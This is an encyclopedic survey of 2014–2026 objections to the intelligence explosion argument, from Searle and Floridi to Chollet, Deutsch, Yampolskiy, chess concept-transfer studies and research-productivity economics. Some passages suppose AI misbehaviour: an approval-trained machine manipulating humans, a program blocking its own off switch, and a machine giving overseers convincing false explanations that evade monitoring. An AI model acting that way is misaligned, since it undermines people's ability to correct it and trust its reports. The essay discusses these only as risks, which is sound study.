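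## 2014 to 2019: objections to the concept of intelligence involved

Hawking, Musk and Bostrom all treated intelligence as something a machine could have more of than a person, and expected greater intelligence to bring power. Between 2014 and 2019, several philosophers and AI researchers objected that this view of intelligence was mistaken. Some of their objections depended on the limits of machines at the time, and so could be disproved by later advances, while others would apply to any computer, however capable.

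### Searle: machines that want nothing

John Searle, already famous for his Chinese room thought experiment, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in October 2014. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following instructions in English. People outside the room think someone inside understands Chinese, but the man is only matching symbols. Searle thought every computer likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them.

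In the review he extended the argument from understanding to motives. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post that quotes him at length, gives his starting point. A person who adds two and two is really adding, whatever anyone else thinks, while a pocket calculator only passes through electrical states that people interpret as addition. Searle concluded that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that a machine can't have real malice without consciousness, so people need not fear that computers will rise up by themselves. Levine infers in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that a computer would not object if people changed its instructions to keep themselves in charge, because it does not want anything.

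In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was wrong, because the danger lies in what a machine does. He pointed out that self-driving cars are dangerous enough for Google to work hard on their safety, and that computers running the whole world economy would be far more dangerous. He also described machines trained on human approval that learn to alter the humans, as the easiest way to get more of it.

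Searle accepted part of this. He found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognised, according to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Those robots would be deadly without being conscious, so the disagreement is about harm that nobody programmed. A machine can cause such harm without wanting anything. A robot vacuum cleaner that empties its container to collect the same dirt again does something its makers never intended, and a program that always picks the action with the highest score will block its own off switch if blocking it raises the score. Careful versions of the warning never relied on malice. Hawking denied that malice was the risk, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concludes that the risk comes from indifference.

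Searle also argued that simulating an organ does not duplicate what it does. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, while an artificial heart does. He thought an artificial brain would similarly have to duplicate the brain's power to produce consciousness, perhaps in a very different material. But a simulation of an engineer designing a chip produces a chip design that a factory can use. Good's argument depends only on the machine producing such designs, not on what it experiences.

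Searle died in September 2025, and that November Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) still used his argument to distinguish AI from human thought. He would have applied the argument even to a machine that behaved exactly like a person, so nothing machines have learned to do since 2014 counts against it. For the same reason, it sets no limit on how machines can behave. It bears on whether a machine can suffer or deserve blame, but hardly at all on whether people could lose control of one.

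### Floridi: tools that people mistake for minds

Searle's review also attacked a book by Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, as the work of a believer in thinking machines. Floridi protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know anything. The two agreed on that point but went on to argue about whether reality consists of information.

In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), Floridi divided the debate between two "Churches". Singularitarians believe in Good's intelligence explosion, while "AItheists" such as Searle insist that no computer could think. Floridi thought both should have focused on tools instead of minds. In a longer version from 2015, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he compared a computer that does a task better than a person to a dishwasher, which washes dishes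 without thinking. Computers succeed partly because people have filled the world with data and devices that suit them. An autopilot, for example, can land an aircraft using memory and calculation where a human pilot uses intelligence.

Floridi accepted that true AI was logically possible but called it "utterly implausible". He disliked arguments that rest on the word "could". Someone who feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, and a person could be a butterfly dreaming of being human, but only the illness is worth planning for. This is a fair criticism of Hawking's argument from physics, which showed only that such AI was possible. Floridi also mocked forecasts based on exponential growth with a joke from *The Economist*. American turkeys more than doubled in weight between 1929 and 2014, and at that rate they would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years.

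Floridi called true AI implausible mainly because scientists understood so little about the brain that nobody knew how to begin building it. Allen had assumed the same thing in 2011, but companies have since built language models without that understanding. Floridi's example of the state of AI in 2016 was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter after 16 hours because users had taught it to post abuse. He had also bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which machines try to pass for people in conversation, before July 2018, and he won. But judges have since often mistaken language models for people in conversation, so this part of his case looks weaker now.

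Floridi (2022) argues in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* that any smart technology has the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros together never gives more than zero. The same reasoning would rule out human intelligence, because a person's brain contains about 86 billion neurons and no single neuron is intelligent.

Floridi's distinction between doing and thinking is also less reassuring than he wanted it to be. If a machine with no intelligence in his sense could design a better machine, and that one a better one still, Good's process would run just as fast, though it would need another name. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of Floridi's lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency that acts effectively without understanding or intention. People have at least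 as much reason to be careful with such an agent as with one that understands what it is doing.

He also called fear of a singularity an irresponsible distraction from poverty, disease and climate change. The strength of this objection depends on the probability of the danger, which he took to be close to nil. Floridi (2016) described Musk's fear in the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* as one of "a Terminator-like super machine intelligence". Musk's own example, the hedge fund's AI that starts a war, does not require such an intelligence.

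### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that machines would surpass people in 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056. He doubted only that a machine's intelligence would then grow exponentially as it redesigned itself, and gave six arguments for this doubt.

| Argument | Claim | Subject |
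|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking dog | Extra speed does not make a mind more intelligent | Concept |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is not a special threshold | Concept |
| Meta-intelligence | Doing a task well differs from getting better at learning | Concept |
| Diminishing returns | Improvements get smaller, or the problems get harder | Limit |
| Limits of intelligence | Physics or complexity may put a ceiling on intelligence | Limit |
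| Computational complexity | Some problems outgrow any increase in computing power | Limit |

Walsh, borrowing an example from Vinge, argued that a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. The comparison doesn't apply to a machine that could already do AI research, because it would still be able to do it when it ran a thousand times faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine might also form better mental representations than people do, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. Walsh's better point is that human intelligence depends on years of experience, which a faster chip may not supply. A machine can gain experience quickly at chess or programming, where it can practise inside a computer, but not where each lesson means waiting for a patient to recover or a crop to grow.

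Walsh saw no reason why human intelligence should be the point at which growth takes off, since Copernicus and Darwin had taught people that they are less special than they thought. He also asked whether the threshold meant an average human or the cleverest who ever lived. Proponents can answer that the threshold is the ability to do AI research, which lies near the human level only because humans now do that research. Walsh allowed that some threshold might exist, but he was right that proponents merely assume people are clever enough to build a machine that crosses it.

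Walsh considered the argument about meta-intelligence one of the strongest objections. Chalmers had written that once people built an AI by machine learning, they would probably soon improve the learning method. Walsh replied that a system can get better at understanding speech without getting any better at learning, and that people had made all the improvements to deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers. This was true of the systems of 2016. Unlike speech recognisers, however, language models can write software, and AI companies use them in their own research, so Walsh's example no longer supports his conclusion. His distinction still holds, because a program that writes good code may still fail to find a better way of learning.

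He added that people find it easier to improve at one task than to become better learners in general, and that intelligence test scores have risen only slowly over a century. However, engineers can change any part of a machine, which people cannot do with their own brains.

One argument about limits is that returns diminish, a question economists and AI researchers have since tried to answer with data. Another concerns complexity. Suppose a computer solves a problem by checking every possible selection from a list of items. Each extra item doubles the number of selections, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. If computers doubled in speed every year for ten years, the longest manageable list would grow from 50 items to 60. No computer, however fast, can solve certain other problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever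 stop.

These limits are real and permanent, but they apply to people too. No computer can calculate every possible game of chess to its end, but chess programs beat every human player because their shortcuts are better than ours. Walsh acknowledged that much of AI relies on such shortcuts. He also acknowledged that nothing suggests human intelligence is close to any physical limit that might exist, so a machine could reach that limit and be far more intelligent than we are.

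Neither side can settle the matter with arguments this general. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) notes that he had published similar arguments a year before Walsh but, after weighing them against the opposing evidence, still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky: can a mind raise itself alone?

François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the popular neural-network software Keras, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life, and that a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never acquire human intelligence, he wrote. He concluded that intelligence belongs to a whole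 system of brain, body, environment and culture, and that improving the brain alone would achieve as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

Chollet therefore concluded that no single mind could start an intelligence explosion. In his view, civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people, and that AI will be no more able than a person to build its successor alone. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and that science has progressed at a roughly steady pace even though civilisation has been improving its own intelligence for thousands of years.

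Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had supported his denial of general intelligence with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern in them, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased:

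chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a chance of about two in three. Someone who always says 73% will do slightly better if the coin really does land heads 73% of the time, but badly with nearly any other coin. The rule adapts to any of these coins within a few hundred tosses. A person is more general than the rule, because a person will notice if heads and tails strictly alternate, a pattern the rule doesn't account for. No predictor is perfectly general, but some work in many more situations than others, and he noted that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

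This is a good answer to the theorem, but the dispute about culture is harder to settle. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go in three days in 2017. It studied no human games and played only against itself, yet it surpassed everything people had discovered about Go over many centuries. He saw no strong reason why a more general program could not do the same with scientific reasoning. But Go has exact rules, and the program learned who had won as soon as each game ended, whereas much of science has neither exact rules nor such immediate feedback.

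Yudkowsky argued that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the difference between exceptional people and others is weak evidence of what other kinds of mind could do. Studying the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown that humans would reach the Moon. Chollet's essay suggests an answer, which is that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had a brain like ours but no writing, let alone rockets. Better brains made human culture possible, but culture then took thousands of years to produce a rocket. An AI would not have to wait so long, because people have already recorded much of that culture in a form it can read.

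He also questioned how much a civilisation gains from having so many brains. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. This is one game, and Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, but it shows how poorly human brains can combine. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times as fast, because they would still have to wait for their computers. He broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady pace, which he blamed on bureaucracy.

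The language models of the 2020s support part of each side's case. They owe most of their abilities to text that people wrote, as Chollet's emphasis on culture would suggest. But a single system can absorb more of that text in a few months than anyone could read in a lifetime, without having a body. This counts against the strong claim that intelligence requires a particular body and upbringing, which was easier to believe when no machine without them could hold a conversation. Chollet's claim that other parts of the system will hold back any single part may still prove right, since it does not depend on what machines could do in 2017. His argument shows that a mind needs some experience of the world, but not that it needs so much that progress must be slow.

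In 2019 Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that is much easier to test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that he defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and that a high score at chess or Go measures only a skill. By this standard AlphaGo Zero was less impressive than it looked, because it played nearly five million games in three days of training and a human master needs only a tiny fraction of that number. It still became the better player, so a machine that learns inefficiently can overtake people if it practises fast enough.

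### Kelly: intelligence has no single scale

Kevin Kelly objected in 2017 that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is not a single dimension. The New Atlantis quotes his challenge to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Zoologists have no measurement that would rank them this way.

Psychologists have found more order among human abilities. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes how they reconciled a general factor of intelligence with separate abilities by arranging them in a hierarchy, in which the general factor influences each specific ability. But this pattern may not hold among machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this does not mean they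 can do everything a person with the same score can do.

An invented example shows how far Kelly's objection reaches. The table gives the scores of a person and a machine on four abilities.

| | Programming | Mathematics | Understanding everyday scenes | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine | 400 | 300 | 60 | 10 |

If all four abilities count equally, the machine averages about 193 and is well ahead. If programming and mathematics count for 10% each and the other two for 40% each, it averages 98 and the person is slightly ahead. The scores don't determine which weights are right, so Kelly is correct that this machine is neither more nor less intelligent than the person overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a graph of "intelligence" rising exponentially makes no sense without a single scale for its vertical axis.

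Two parts of the older argument still hold. First, a machine that scored above 100 in every column would come out ahead whatever the weights, so a machine could in principle be superintelligent even though no single scale exists. Second, AI research depends much more on programming and mathematics than on handling objects, so a machine as uneven as the one in the table might still help a great deal in building its successor. This fits Chalmers's version of the argument, which concerns a single ability that amplifies itself.

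Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2014 article with Hawking, answered Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that if "smarter than a human" has no meaning, "smarter than a gorilla" has no meaning either, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from people. Some chimpanzees beat humans at tests of short-term memory, but this has been of little benefit to them.

The unevenness of today's AI systems makes Kelly's objection more relevant, though it never depended on how capable machines were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such systems "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. They consider this pattern much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at everything. It also means that one absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, is weak evidence against a system's general ability, much as optical illusions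 are weak evidence against ours. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that anyone who waits for a machine with human-like abilities in every area before preparing for a superhuman one may be caught unprepared.

### Ng and Russell: overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had a more practical objection. In 2015 he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that the problem might arise in the distant future, but saw nothing useful anyone could do about it yet.

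Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there. Overpopulation on Mars was a remote worry partly because nobody was trying to send billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily to build machines as capable as humans. He also argued that how early to start depends on how long a solution would take, and that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act.

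Ng's comparison relied heavily on how far AI still had to go in 2015, and it has lost most of its force. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Google DeepMind's 2025 statement that AGI "could be here within the coming years". But Ng had a point that it is hard to work on a machine that does not exist yet. Some early safety research concerned machines that would prove mathematically that their successors were sound, but AI companies went on to build neural networks that nobody knows how to check in that way.

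## 2011 to 2025: whether any thought is beyond human understanding

A machine could be far better than people at most tasks and still produce nothing that people could not understand. The claim that events will pass beyond human understanding therefore needs a further argument. Vinge compared people facing superintelligent machines to animals, which cannot follow human thought. The comparison holds only if there are some thoughts that humans cannot have, or cannot have fast enough to matter.

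### Deutsch: people as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion that quotes the book at length, gives Deutsch's answer. If Rees meant that brains are too slow or remember too little, computers can compensate, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If he meant that some other mind could grasp things that people could not, even with any amount of help, Deutsch thought this was no better than believing in the supernatural.

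Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, used the same reasoning against the fear that people will be to AGIs as insects are to people. It amounts to four steps:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer, meaning one with a certain basic set of operations, can carry out the computations of any other computer.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense.
4. People can therefore think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can equalise both.

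Penrose would reject the first step, since he believes that brains do something no computer program can. But if he is right, people have an advantage over computers. The second step is a standard result about machines with unlimited memory. Because a brain's memory is limited, Deutsch's argument needs the pencil and the computer to extend it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. A person could work through a program by hand without knowing what it was for, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. If the program were an AGI having a brilliant idea, the person would have carried out every step of the idea and might still not understand it. One contributor to the online discussion, drawing on a childhood memory, argued that a child in kindergarten can learn the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic but would have no idea why anyone would do them or how they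 related to anything else.

Besides his argument from computation, Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", who can create new explanations without limit. He suspects that this ability arrived in one jump and has no higher level above it. He offers this tentatively. History gives it some support, because brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers later produced quantum theory. But no theorem about computers shows that a mind able to explain many things can explain everything. Even if there is no barrier, understanding might not keep growing. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls his hope that it will "an example of delusional thinking".

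### McGinn and Chomsky: cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn has defended the opposite view since 1989. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand the theory. His main example is the connection between the brain and consciousness. People know their experiences by introspection and their brains by observation, and McGinn argues that neither can reveal what links the two. He thinks the link is an ordinary natural fact, not a miracle, and that a differently built mind might grasp it easily.

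The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their abilities. His example is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork, because it has no concept of a prime number and would not gain one with more practice. Chomsky thinks any real ability comes with such limits. For example, the inborn structure that lets a child pick up a human language in a few years would also make some other conceivable languages impossible to learn that way.

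McGinn's position shows a gap in Deutsch's answer to Rees. A fact that no human can explain may still have an explanation, so someone can believe in such facts without believing in the supernatural. Deutsch assumes that if no human could explain something, it has no explanation, which is the point in dispute.

Rats are a poor model for people, though, because people can write things down, ask colleagues and define new terms using old ones. People have also acquired concepts for which evolution did nothing to prepare them. They cannot picture a four-dimensional cube, but they can work out that it has 16 corners, because a square has 4, a cube has 8, and each added dimension doubles the number. Chomsky's answer is that physicists after Newton gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. They could calculate the pull of the Sun on the Earth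 without making sense of how one body acts on another across empty space. If he is right, people have made accurate predictions for three centuries with only partial understanding.

Neither side can easily test its view. People cannot list the things they are unable to think of, and a question that no one has answered in 300 years may just be hard. Even if people cannot understand some truths, machines might not understand them either, especially machines that learned most of their concepts from human writing. But when a machine plainly outperforms people, researchers can look for a concept that it uses and people lack, then test whether people can learn it.

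### Yampolskiy: too long to follow or too short to be accurate

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people will fail to understand advanced AI even if they have every concept involved. His first claim, unexplainability, is that certain AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

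His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all 100 facts and every weight in the network, and would be useless to the applicant. A short explanation might include only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

He compares explanation to lossless file compression to show that the difficulty is unavoidable. No method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight sequences of three binary digits but only seven shorter sequences, even counting the empty one, so any method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same code. Some decisions must therefore be impossible to shorten too.

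The counting argument shows that some sequences cannot be compressed, but it does not show that the decisions of a useful AI system are among them, as Yampolskiy's conclusion requires. A good explanation also need not reproduce everything inside the system. If the mortgage network refuses every applicant with no income, whatever the other 99 facts are, then "you have no income" is a short and completely accurate explanation. Yampolskiy describes a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could follow that explanation, which conflicts with his conclusion that no "non-trivial explanation" can be both accurate and understandable. These objections do not refute his more modest claim about certain decisions. When 100 facts each affect a decision slightly, there may be no accurate explanation shorter than the whole calculation.

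Two of his other arguments are weaker. He treats each decision as a mathematical conjecture and each explanation as its proof, and cites Gödel's theorem that some true conjectures have no proof. But a machine that reasons within the same formal system could not prove them either, so the theorem gives machines no advantage over people. He also suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 are out of reach because nobody has scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult a concept is.

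Some of the difficulty may also come from how engineers now build AI. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that neural networks are opaque because of their design, in which a huge number of adjustable values form a mass without separate parts. Erden thinks engineers could reasonably expect to understand a better-designed system at some higher level, even if they could not follow every detail. On this view, the opacity is a fault in one technology and is weak evidence about the limits of human minds.

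### Never, or not in time

Yampolskiy grants that people could in theory follow a superintelligent machine's explanations if they had infinite time, and Deutsch accepts that people are slower than machines and remember less. They therefore agree more than they seem to about what is possible in principle, and differ mainly over whether the practical limits will last.

Those limits are severe. Suppose a machine carries out a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A person checking them by hand at one per second would need nearly 32,000 years. Nobody would check a machine this way if a shorter explanation existed, but where Yampolskiy is right that none does, being able to check the machine in theory is of no practical use.

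Deutsch's remedy is technology that speeds up human thought as machines improve. This might work, but people would need it before the machines got far ahead, and computers have improved much faster than brain-computer connections. The contributor who recalled childhood accepted that a gradually enhanced brain could come to understand anything. But the enhanced person could not explain it to an unenhanced person today, just as an adult could not explain advanced physics to a small child.

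Most of the warnings would apply even if people could eventually understand everything machines produce, because the understanding could come too late. If someone used one of the incomprehensible weapons that Hawking and his colleagues feared, an explanation fifty years later would not help. The risk depends on how fast people can understand new things compared with how fast machines produce them. Suppose that machines produce one new design a week and a team of specialists needs a year to understand each. After ten years there are 520 designs, of which the team understands ten. More teams would close the gap if output stayed at one design a week, but not if it doubled every year and the number of specialists did not.

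A practical limit is also easier to manage than cognitive closure. People can slow the machines down, work on the most dangerous designs first, or refuse to use what they do not yet understand, as Solomonoff recommended in 1985. They can sometimes check a result without understanding it, as when they use computers to verify mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read. Yampolskiy objects that restricting a machine to decisions it can explain would make its decisions worse, which may be unsafe. That is a real drawback, but a bank or a hospital might gladly accept it. More worryingly, he argues that an advanced machine could offer a simple and convincing explanation that was false. A person who could not follow the full account would have no direct way to distinguish such an explanation from an honest simplification.

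### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and Oxford, used chess to test whether people can learn a superhuman machine's knowledge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched for new ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

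AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, one list for each of its layers. The program also searches ahead, which yields a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a set of weights v that gives the preferred line at least as high a score as a worse line at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers along the preferred and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The method minimizes the total size of the weights, so most of them are zero. Suppose a network had only three numbers, which went from (2, 5, 1) to (3, 6, 1) along the preferred line and from (2, 1, 1) to (3, 2, 4) along the worse one. A weight on the second number alone would separate the two lines, and would be a candidate for the concept behind the plan. The researchers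 did not need to know the concept beforehand.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

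Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took a three-phase test. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

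| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 afterwards.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a small weakness near the opposing king, which made it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. By the usual count, that exchange gives up nine points for six. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this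 concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

The gains are encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the training had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but call the result a proof of concept because the sample was so small. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the examples may simply have led the players to look for strange moves. The researchers had compared their computer students with others trained on randomly chosen positions, but they did not make the same comparison with grandmasters.

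The design also limits what the experiment can show about human understanding in general. The team discarded every concept that a weaker program did not learn, which removed many of the concepts people would be least likely to learn. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge was "not beyond human grasp". That reasonably describes the concepts tested, but not everything AlphaZero knows. In the summary of the published version, Schut and colleagues write more carefully that the concepts seem to be "at the frontier of human understanding".

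The grandmasters also learned from examples, without being told the idea behind them. The researchers tried to describe the ideas but warned that their words might not capture the concepts' full depth. So a person can learn to use a machine's idea that no one can fully put into words, much as people learn to recognise faces. This gets around Yampolskiy's dilemma for someone who wants to play better chess, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether a machine's plan is safe, because they need to know the reasons for it.

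### Machine concepts with no human counterpart

AlphaZero shares many concepts with people, although it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes how researchers could read many familiar chess concepts from its network. Other work suggests that the resemblance fades deeper inside such systems. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Accuracy may also fall because the familiar concepts are no longer needed once the network is close to choosing a move.

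In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose searching language models for concepts that have no adequate human counterpart. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign", and define them as the distinctions that a model represents and uses but people cannot interpret. A human concept that a model lacks would not count, nor would an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts, such as a mermaid.

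Pierucci and colleagues begin with a mathematical argument that such concepts could exist. People can write down only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an idealised network with infinitely many possible states has more ways of dividing up those states than that, so some divisions have no description. A real network has finitely many states, so every division can be described, but the description may be very long. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states and about 10³⁰⁸ ways of dividing them into two groups. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and of no use to a network. The same calculation applies to brain cells, so it cannot show that machines think in ways people do not. They accept that only experiments can show whether models use any such concepts.

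They also suggest why researchers keep finding familiar concepts in AI models. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as refusal or deception, collect labelled examples, and look for a matching pattern in the network. This method is unlikely to find a concept that nobody has a label for. They propose starting with the network instead. Researchers would find a pattern that recurs across many inputs, change it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes consistently before asking what the pattern means. A pattern would be a candidate for a concept beyond human understanding if its effects were clear and repeatable but every attempted interpretation was poor or unstable.

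In one imagined case, the same pattern in a model responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that does not resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be using a more precise distinction that no human word captures.

Even a real example would not establish cognitive closure, because people who cannot yet interpret a pattern may later invent the concept they lack, as they once invented the concept of a prime number. Schut and colleagues also started from the network without human labels, and the grandmasters in their study appear to have learned some of the concepts the researchers found. The evidence for closure would be stronger if many specialists had studied a pattern for years, with examples and full access to the model, and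 still could not predict when it would appear.

The proposal matters for safety even if humans can learn every such concept. People who monitor AI models look for things they can name, such as deception or the pursuit of power, and might miss a harmful decision that depended on an unnamed distinction. If they could locate the pattern and measure its effects, they might be able to suppress it long before anyone could say what it meant.

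## 2020 to 2026: whether self-improvement would speed up or stall

The faster advanced AI improves, the less time people would have to understand and control it. Its speed of improvement depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder to find. Bostrom called the difficulty of making further improvements recalcitrance, and Allen expected it to slow progress, but neither measured it. Economists have since tried to, first in other kinds of research and then in AI.

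### Ever more researchers for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the product of two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Moore's law suits this method because it held steady for decades. They found that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found research productivity falling everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms.

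The 18-fold increase is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems, because it was spread over about 21 doublings of chip density between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the work that machine researchers can do, which would far outweigh a 14% increase. This comparison assumes that machines can do all the research and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and both assumptions are doubtful. Still, the growing need for researchers is a bigger problem for human research, which cannot keep multiplying its staff, than for research by machines that can.

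### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

David Thorstad uses the same figures to argue the opposite in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate all the way to superintelligence.

He first argues that the burden of proof is on the proponents, because growth this fast, sustained over such a range, would be extraordinary and so requires extraordinarily good evidence. This is a reason to start out sceptical, but it isn't evidence about AI.

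Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that handing the research to machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. He is right about where the difficulty lies, but it stops an intelligence explosion only if it grows faster than the research effort.

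His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. Fourth, physical limits constrain growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, denser chips are harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These constraints apply much more to hardware than to software, which can improve without new chips.

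Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best circuits increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

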